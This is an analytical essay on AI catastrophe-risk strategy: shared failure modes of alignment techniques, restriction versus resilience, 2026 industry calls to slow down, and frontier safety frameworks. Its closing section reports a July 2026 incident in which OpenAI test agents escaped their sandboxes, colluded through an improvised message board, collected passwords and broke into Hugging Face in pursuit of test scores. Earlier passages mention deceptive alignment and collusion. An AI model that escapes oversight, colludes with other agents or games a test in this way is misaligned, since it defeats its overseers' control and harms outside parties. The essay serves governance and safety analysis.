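*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem within a single layer, the techniques developers use to stop AI systems from acquiring harmful goals. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always failed in the same conditions, they would all fail together 10% of the time, and using all ten would be no safer than using one.

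They compare seven techniques. Three are fairly cheap and fit the way companies already train their models: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI system rates highly, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. The others are:

- debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge;
- representation engineering, which changes a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty;
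- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one.

Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique. "Perhaps" means they were unsure whether a condition would defeat one more technique.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
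|---|---|
| Systems apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | 6 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4, perhaps 5 |
| Systems start pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a system misbehave widely | 4 |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3, perhaps 4 |
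| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | 2, perhaps 3 |

The three cheap techniques share five of these weaknesses, so a company that used all of them would have much less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because Dung and Mai rate only one condition, the first in the table, as a clear threat to both. They recommend more research on combining the two, but they know of no one who has built debate into a leading general-purpose system, so nobody knows whether the combination would work.

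The analysis is a useful warning but a poor basis for calculating risk. Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They count a condition as a weakness if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques that share a weakness might not fail together. Some of the ratings are also doubtful. For example, their table shows iterated amplification as having no problem with deception or collusion, but they write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

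### Shared causes to look for

The most obvious shared cause of failure in AI safety is reliance on the same AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. Suppose a company uses one model to write code, watch for suspicious behaviour and test its next model. If that model has a blind spot, or goals of its own, the monitoring and the testing could both miss the same danger. Using another company's model as the monitor might help, but less than expected if both companies trained their models in similar ways.

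Layers of defence can also depend on the same equipment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. An emergency team that relies on AI to summarise reports and draft instructions has a similar problem if the emergency is an AI system that nobody can trust.

Sometimes the weakness that several defences share is an institution or an assumption. Avin and colleagues point out that before the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. A government that gave one agency both jobs for AI could weaken its rules on misuse, accidents and loss of control all at once. In Britain's influenza plan, the assumption that nobody could contain a new virus weakened the case for both border controls and contact tracing.

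One disaster can also disable the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to theirs that the parked planes blocked the usual taxiing route, and others had to taxi along the runway. A regional war could similarly end the cooperation governments would need to stop a pandemic or shut down a rogue AI system.

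Planners are unlikely to find every such connection in advance. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee all the ways small failures will combine. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse, since they act quickly and people are adding them to systems that are already complex. A partial solution is to build in slack, such as a delay before an automated decision takes effect, so people have time to notice a problem they did not predict.

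An intelligent opponent can also cause a shared failure deliberately. A storm would hit while the generators are under repair only by chance, but a terrorist or a misaligned AI system could wait for that moment. Failure rates from accidents are therefore too low for these pathways. Planners can get better evidence from exercises in which one team tries to defeat all the layers together.

### Testing a claim that a measure is broad

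People often call a measure general without saying which pathways it affects. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, from the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, describes resilience as a "threat-agnostic approach", but it defines resilience measures as those that raise the capability an AI system would need to disempower humanity, a definition based on takeover. Some of its suggestions are broad, such as general disaster preparedness and keeping advanced AI out of nuclear weapons control. Others, such as offering misaligned systems some resources in return for cooperating, would not help against a human dictator.

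The mistake can change a planner's decision. In the earlier example, the broad measure cut the risk from every pathway by a fifth, so it removed 2 of the 10 points on either view. If it turns out to have no effect on takeover, it removes only 0.8 points on the takeover-heavy view and 1.6 on the mixed view, while the targeted measure still removes 3 and 1 respectively. A planner using maximin, who chose the broad measure before, should now split her budget, which guarantees 1.3 points instead of 0.8.

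A planner should check whether a defence against one pathway makes another worse. A switch that could shut down every large AI system in a country would help against a rogue system, but it would also give great power to whoever controlled it, including the leaders of a coup. AI tools that repair security flaws could protect a power grid from terrorists, but they need access to the grid, and a misaligned system could use that access to attack it.

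Evidence that a measure works usually comes from smaller emergencies. Hospitals find out in ordinary power cuts whether their generators start, and the result should apply fairly well to a cyberattack that cuts the power, because the generators do the same job. It is weaker evidence about an attack that also stops fuel deliveries for months. *Hazards with escalation potential*, a report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and its partners, finds that the hazards most likely to grow into global catastrophes tend to affect several systems and to bypass the usual means of coping. A good record in ordinary emergencies is therefore weakest as evidence of how a measure would perform in a global catastrophe.

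### Measuring a society's capacity

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-part assessment of a country. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country could use straight after a shock, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term efforts to reduce the danger, such as training more security specialists or requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

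Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better government cybersecurity. They did not attempt an overall score, and they could not easily tell whether Australia was prepared enough because they had no standard of adequate resilience or comparable results from other countries. They also found no cybersecurity index with detailed enough data.

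Some of their proposed indicators are only loosely connected to what they are meant to measure. For example, they suggest estimating a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from how many people there use GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A country could have many programmers but few who know how to restore a hospital's computers after an attack.

For biological risks, they drew on the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second out of 195 countries. New Zealand came 35th, but had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person in 2020 than either. Its remoteness explains part of the difference, and a high score may reflect good laboratories that a government fails to use well. Even so, the pandemic was one of the few real tests of such an index, and the overall ranking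 was a poor guide to how countries fared.

The Australian trial covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control, but decided that researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. The framework therefore measures readiness for misuse rather than general preparedness. The 2026 Singapore Consensus shows that interest in the wider problem has grown. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and made societal resilience a separate area of research because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. But it proposes research and does not rate any country's preparedness.

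Measuring general resilience is hard even for familiar disasters. Many things contribute to it, researchers disagree about how to weigh them, and there may be few past shocks to check the weights against. It is more reliable to measure particular tasks directly, such as how many infected people contact tracers could handle each week, or how long engineers would need to restart the power grid without their usual software. Planners can measure these in an exercise and repeat it to see whether performance has improved. The results won't give an overall score for resilience against AI, but they are harder to misread than a score.

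### Why general preparedness is easy to underfund

Spending is harder to defend when its benefits are poorly measured. A minister who pays for a flood barrier can point to the town it protects, but one who pays for spare capacity may go years with nothing to show for it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* says that policymakers tend to neglect issues that are complex, emerging, technical or chronic, and that global catastrophic risk is all four.

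Founders Pledge thinks philanthropists have neglected resilience to AI risks too, and gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, to study how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. Founders Pledge gives no figures for how funders divide their money between prevention and resilience, and it raises money for this kind of work, so its view needs independent support. Even if funders have neglected resilience, that alone wouldn't justify more spending, because they may have stayed away out of doubt that anyone can tell whether the work succeeds.

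Preparedness is easier to fund when it pays for itself in ordinary times. Jackson argues that countries and companies should want resilience for competitive reasons, because accidents and misuse reduce what they gain from AI. A country that adopted advanced AI later but suffered less disruption could eventually overtake one that adopted it first. A finance ministry therefore has a reason to pay for backup systems and incident response even if it does not believe in any existential pathway. The argument is much weaker for defences that would matter only in a catastrophe, such as food production without sunlight, so planners who want those will have to justify the spending on other grounds.

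## Choosing between restricting AI and building resilience

Restricting AI means trying to keep anyone from building a dangerous system, while building resilience means preparing to limit the damage if someone does, for example with backup power and disease surveillance. Supporters of each strategy consider it the safe choice when the pathway is unknown. Supporters of restriction argue that if nobody builds a system that could take over, help with a coup or design a pathogen, planners don't need to know which of these it would have done. Supporters of resilience argue that some defences work against many threats. A hospital that can run without its computer network, for instance, is better protected whoever attacks it. The two strategies act at different stages, so a society could in principle pursue both. But some restrictions weaken its defences, and some ways of strengthening those defences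 spread powerful AI more widely.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They decline to put probabilities on AI risks because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model to base the estimates on. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

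Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation fails this test. Nonproliferation policies limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare these policies with the control of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers may publish.

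Falling costs would add to the problem. If the cost of training a given system halved every year, one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. Inspectors who began with a few enormous data centres would end up watching thousands of ordinary businesses.

Nonproliferation also depends on a single chokepoint. If someone leaks a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the restriction fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it may have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many companies build on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as when computer worms in the 2000s exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows.

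If AI proves controllable, restriction also does harm by keeping useful tools from defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software tools anyone could download have for years found security flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

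These examples come from computer security, where societies could recover from their mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. For biological attacks, they recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

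Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, and describe three of them as "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops. The fourth includes releasing open models, promoting competition between developers, and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but still cautiously recommend them, provided that governments prepare to change course. However, a government that later decides against open models can stop new releases but cannot recall the copies people already have.

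### The case for a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team and give the team's view, not that of MIRI as a whole. The table shows how much risk they think each response would involve. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

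| Response | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
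| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher favour a halt because they regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. The halt would last until researchers had "justified confidence" that development could resume without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. They doubt society could rely on defensive technology in the meantime, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

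They argue separately for the Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical equipment that would allow a halt. Governments could build it without agreeing that a halt is necessary, and could use it against terrorists or a rogue system. A sceptic about AI takeover could therefore support it, at least if she trusted governments not to use it for something else.

Barnett and Scher's ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They rate the halt safer than today's light regulation on three of the four risks, but no safer on lock-in. They acknowledge that a halt is not a complete strategy, and their ratings don't cover a gradual loss of human influence. They also reject the US National Project, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands, as firmly as Narayanan and Kapoor would. The two pairs disagree most about whether to impose a halt on everyone.

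Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects to resilience more directly. Asked in a survey how societies could become more resilient to AI, he replied that all other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems and thinks other measures could reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

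Krueger is right that recovery, the last of the three layers of defence, can't help after extinction, since stored food is useless if nobody survives. But checking DNA orders might stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Either a ban or a defence could fail to prevent extinction, so the planner has to compare how likely each is to work.

A planner may reduce the risk more by combining a ban on AI with defences than by using either alone. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a ban has a 30% chance of holding and would remove all the risk if it held. The ban alone cuts the risk to 7%. Defences that stop a fifth of catastrophes cut it to 8% on their own and to 5.6% when combined with the ban. But if those defences include open models that reduce the ban's chance of holding to 10%, the combined risk is 7.2%, slightly higher than with the ban alone.

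### Calls to slow down in 2026

Some people at AI companies want to slow development without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported a higher count a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories say that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. Their request resembles Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, but it doesn't include a commitment to use the tools.

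The signatories disagreed on whether anyone should use these tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

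In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who can check what a company does but do not slow it down. The other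 steps would require an exemption from US antitrust law and agreements between governments.

By December, companies had made the most progress on admitting evaluators. OpenAI had promised to admit them too, and Anthropic had begun working with some. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), says the companies were not giving evaluators the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Agreements between companies still carried legal risks in November, when the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

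Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The United States and China did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit how quickly either country trains new models.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was still proposing laws that would let a government slow every company at once. He also announced that Anthropic would slow down somewhat on its own. It postponed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). It would also test a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants the law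 to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

Six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei thinks could make a large difference. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with Barnett and Scher is mainly about what governments can achieve; otherwise, it is about how dangerous it is to continue.

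### Effects on the five pathways

Restriction can mean stopping all AI development or letting only a few organisations continue. Resilience can mean strengthening defences or making powerful AI widely available. These measures can have opposite effects on the same pathway, so the table lists them separately.

| Pathway | Worldwide halt | AI limited to a few | General defences | Open access to AI |
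|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Helps | Helps only if the few are careful | Help against weaker systems | Makes it worse |
| Misuse | Helps against future systems | Helps until others catch up | Help | Helps attackers and defenders |
| Gradual loss of influence | Delays it | Does little | Help somewhat | Could help or harm |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Could help or harm | Makes it worse | Help | Helps |
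| War between states | Helps if the major powers agree | Makes it worse | Do little to prevent it | Could help or harm |

A halt in AI development reduces the risk of takeover most, because developers would not build the systems most likely to succeed at it. It reduces the risk of misuse less, since criminals would keep the models they already have. Companies could also keep replacing workers with existing systems, so people could still lose influence during a halt, though probably more slowly.

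Some resilience policies could worsen the gradual loss of human influence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets, which should help people keep their influence. But they also want governments to help businesses adopt AI, and Kulveit and colleagues think people lose influence because institutions stop needing their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into jobs supervising AI. If they are wrong, helping businesses adopt AI would speed up the loss of influence.

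A halt would make war less likely if the major powers accepted it, because none of them would need to fear a rival's sudden lead. If one country refused, the others might have to choose between abandoning the halt and attacking that country's data centres. Kapoor and Narayanan note that governments have sometimes resorted to military confrontation to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Open access could reduce the fear of a sudden lead without an agreement, but it would also give more states AI they could use in a war.

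### How restriction can concentrate power

Suppose a government allows only one closely guarded project to develop the most powerful AI. This halves the risk of AI takeover, because the project is more careful than competing companies would be. But it doubles the risk that a small group will seize power, because whoever controls the project has no rival with comparable AI. These figures are invented, and Barnett and Scher would probably reject the first, since they expect a national project to race against other countries.

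The policy halves the risk of takeover and doubles the risk of seizure of power, so it reduces the total only if takeover is more than twice as large a risk as seizure of power. For example, if takeover accounts for 4 points of the total risk and seizure of power for 1, the total falls by 1 point. If they account for 1 and 2 points respectively, it rises by 1.5.

This makes the planner's problem harder than choosing between a targeted measure and a broad one. When a measure can only reduce risk, a planner who misjudges the pathways gets less risk reduction for her money, but this policy could leave her worse off than doing nothing. If she couldn't tell which of the two cases was right, she would reject the policy under minimax regret, because her regret would be 1.5 points if she wrongly adopted it and only 1 point if she wrongly rejected it.

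She could also change the policy so that courts and the legislature had to approve important uses of the system. The risk of a seizure of power might then rise by only a quarter, in which case the policy would reduce overall risk by 1.75 points in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. A planner should therefore look for safeguards of this kind before deciding which pathway matters more.

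Under a worldwide halt, nobody would gain exclusive use of more powerful AI, but the officials who monitor advanced chips and shut down forbidden projects could use that power against political opponents, or secretly continue the research they had banned for everyone else. Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse an Off Switch, but think careful design and enforcement by several countries would reduce the danger. Inspectors from rival states would have good reason to expose one another's cheating. But if training became much cheaper, even honest inspectors would need to search far more widely, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn.

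### Why both strategies depend on a view about takeover

A planner who thinks superintelligent AI has almost no chance of taking over would struggle to justify a decades-long halt to AI development. A halt would still make misuse and war less likely, but she could work on both through laboratory security, stronger defences and diplomacy, without giving up most of the benefits of better AI. If she thinks takeover is the default outcome, as Barnett and Scher do, general defences look inadequate, because a system that reliably outplays people the way a chess program does could find a way round them.

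The results of Narayanan and Kapoor's own test also depend on whether people can control AI. Limiting AI to a few organisations fails if people can control it, because this concentrates power for no good reason, while openly releasing the most powerful models fails if people cannot. Each side can call its strategy robust only by giving little weight to the futures in which that strategy would do serious harm.

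Narayanan and Kapoor defend this choice by calling catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning one whose true probability might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations settled the question. The comparison supports their call for more research. However, the astronomers had years to check before the asteroid could arrive, and they could measure its path without making a collision more likely. AI developers may not learn whether they can control a superintelligent system until they have built one.

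Narayanan and Kapoor also expect warning because an organisation would test a system on less important decisions before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry would fail such tests. A deceptive system might pass, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and note that defenders can examine a model's internals. Barnett and Scher reply in effect that researchers cannot yet inspect an advanced system's motivations properly, and do not know how to even in principle. Researchers can investigate this disagreement on today's models, for example by training hidden goals into some models and asking other teams to find those goals.

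### Measures both sides could accept

Supporters of both strategies could accept requirements for companies to disclose risks and report incidents, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers. They could also support checks on DNA orders, better security for hospitals and more technical expertise in government. These measures help people detect and contain harm without restricting who may build AI. Yet in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, despite agreement on all three. They partly blame the way the US government works, because resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies.

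People who favour resilience might also accept some restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan are most suspicious of restrictions that act before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burden people who would not cause it, and bypass normal lawmaking. A halt imposed by emergency decree would do all three, while a law that let a court shut down a system already attacking hospitals would do none. Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would fall in between, because it would burden developers before any harm but need a vote in Congress.

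Short delays could also make defences more effective. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that developers may need to slow down so that society has time to "harden". Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals need nine months to fix them, and open models will have the same ability in six months. Hospitals that start at once will still be exposed for three months. Delaying the open models by three months would close the gap, but only if the hospitals kept fixing the flaws during the delay.

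### Evidence that could change either side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest measuring whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in each field, and how quickly people adopt it for important tasks. The case for relying on resilience would be weaker if attackers exploited flaws faster than well-equipped defenders could fix them, or if hospitals and courts handed decisions to AI within months. Evidence that AI can be dangerous before anyone adopts it would also weaken the case, since they expect most of the risk to come from deployment. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 did so during an internal test. Amodei also says that AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, which can happen inside a company even if the rest of the economy hasn't changed.

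Barnett and Scher would end a halt once researchers could show that further development was safe. Reliable ways of finding hidden goals, tested on increasingly capable systems, would therefore weaken their case for a halt. Proof that people could train dangerous systems on ordinary computers would make a halt harder to enforce without making takeover any less likely.

Both sides could learn from how far the best AI models are ahead of the ones anyone can download. If the lead stays at a few months, restricting access to the best models gives defenders little time, and only a halt that covers nearly every developer could give them much more. If it grows to several years, even a modest restriction could give hospitals and laboratories time to prepare, but the few companies or governments with the best models would also have longer to use their advantage.

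## Writing pathways into rules and revising them

A planner who expects new evidence to change her mind can decide in advance how she will respond and write that decision down as a rule. An inspector must be able to check whether the rule applies. He can test whether a model helps a beginner make a known biological weapon, but not whether it is dangerous in a way nobody has thought of. Companies and governments have therefore written most of their rules for advanced AI around a short list of named pathways.

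### How a risk gets onto a company's list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for preventing severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing pathways to severe harm more dangerous, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open new pathways, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

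*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five tests a risk must pass before OpenAI sets thresholds for it. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of human influence could pass most of these tests, since it might be both severe and irreversible. But it would not count as measurable, because nobody knows how to measure how much one model contributes to it.

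OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories for risks that don't yet meet all five criteria. The categories include a model's ability to undermine safeguards and to work alone for long periods. They have no thresholds, so OpenAI has not committed to any particular action when a model's abilities in these categories improve.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency in a system as complicated as AI and the society using it, and that open-ended standards let a regulator respond to surprises. However, a company can't be sure in advance that it complies with such a standard, and a regulator under political pressure can more easily find a reason not to enforce it.

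### The risks named in current rules

Other developers have policies like OpenAI's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they share several features, including conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy, though each company manages risk in its own way.

Governments have also added rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The table compares the main documents. "CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

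| Rules | Risks they name | What follows when a model reaches a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Safeguards before release and, at the higher threshold, during development |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Stronger safeguards and a risk report, but no promise to pause without a significant lead over competitors |
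| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, systems that undermine human control | Stronger security and a review of the safety evidence before release |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | No release until the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level |
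| SB 53 (September 2025) | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI, AI that evades its developer's or user's control | Whatever the company has promised in its own framework |

Of the two government documents, only the EU Code requires companies to look for risks beyond those it names. They must consider threats to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the Code's examples include concentration of power. But the AI Act covers only actual or "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and SB 53 has a similar limit. Kolt and colleagues criticise the AI Act's limit because complex systems often fail in ways that nobody foresaw. A government can still punish a company for not looking for risks, though it could hardly punish one for missing something unforeseeable.

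Requiring companies to search for risks doesn't guarantee that they will find new ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, describes a broad process for identifying risks that draws on outside experts and government agencies. The process produced the same four categories that the Code already names.

The Code changed what OpenAI covers. The company had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its governance framework includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release rather than test them beforehand, so the new category has less force than the others.

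None of these documents sets a threshold for war between states, a seizure of power by a small group, or a gradual loss of human influence. A model that helped a president replace disloyal officials could stay below every threshold in the table. These thresholds are missing partly because most of the rules apply to developers, who can test their own models but can't do much about rivalry between states. A government that relied on company frameworks would still need separate plans for these pathways.

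### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no access to the internet, and had turned off some safeguards to find out what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out of the sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work of escaping and breaking in.

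Many copies of the models were running at once as agents, each supposed to work separately on its own task. But they found a way to leave one another messages in shared software, and they used this improvised message board to exchange discoveries, divide up work and ask for help. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

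The agents seem to have wanted a better score. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by looking for solutions online and rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. Most agents already had the right answer, but they had read about the test online and believed they also had to show that they had found it in the intended way. METR likewise concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

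Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and gaining access that might be useful to the group. This is a limited example of a system seeking resources because they help with many goals, which is part of the conventional account of AI takeover. Some agents also recognised that attacking another company was probably outside their instructions, but continued.

The damage was limited, and OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

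### Whether the lists covered it

Observers told Booth that the incident was the first real case of loss of control, while Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's governance framework lists both cyberattacks and loss of control, so on paper it covered the incident.

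The rules attached to those categories fitted the incident less well. The governance framework describes cyber risk mainly as help for malicious people, but no malicious person was involved in July. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, but OpenAI calls most of its thresholds for loss of control exploratory. The framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, with some exceptions for internal models that get around oversight. In the Preparedness Framework, undermining safeguards was only a research category. No threshold in either document covered agents that communicated without permission or adopted one another's goals.

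A critic had pointed out some of these weaknesses in 2025. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, the critic welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company but calls the planned safeguards against them inadequate. The critic also objects that the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

SB 53 also leaves it unclear whether a company must report such an episode. The law requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents were taking a hacking test, but it wasn't designed to make them escape. Lawyers could also disagree about whether the agents had deceived anyone and how much the episode raised the risk of catastrophe.

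There is also a good case that the categories were adequate. OpenAI ran the tests because it had already identified cyber capability as dangerous. Its technical report on the incident says that the safeguards it uses on released products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe, so OpenAI had a suitable defence but had not switched it on. An internal team had also noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of either, and another category on the list would not have changed that.

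The cyber threshold did lead to action a few weeks later. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of new test results, and it paused some work on the model. By 1 September it had enough evidence to say in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

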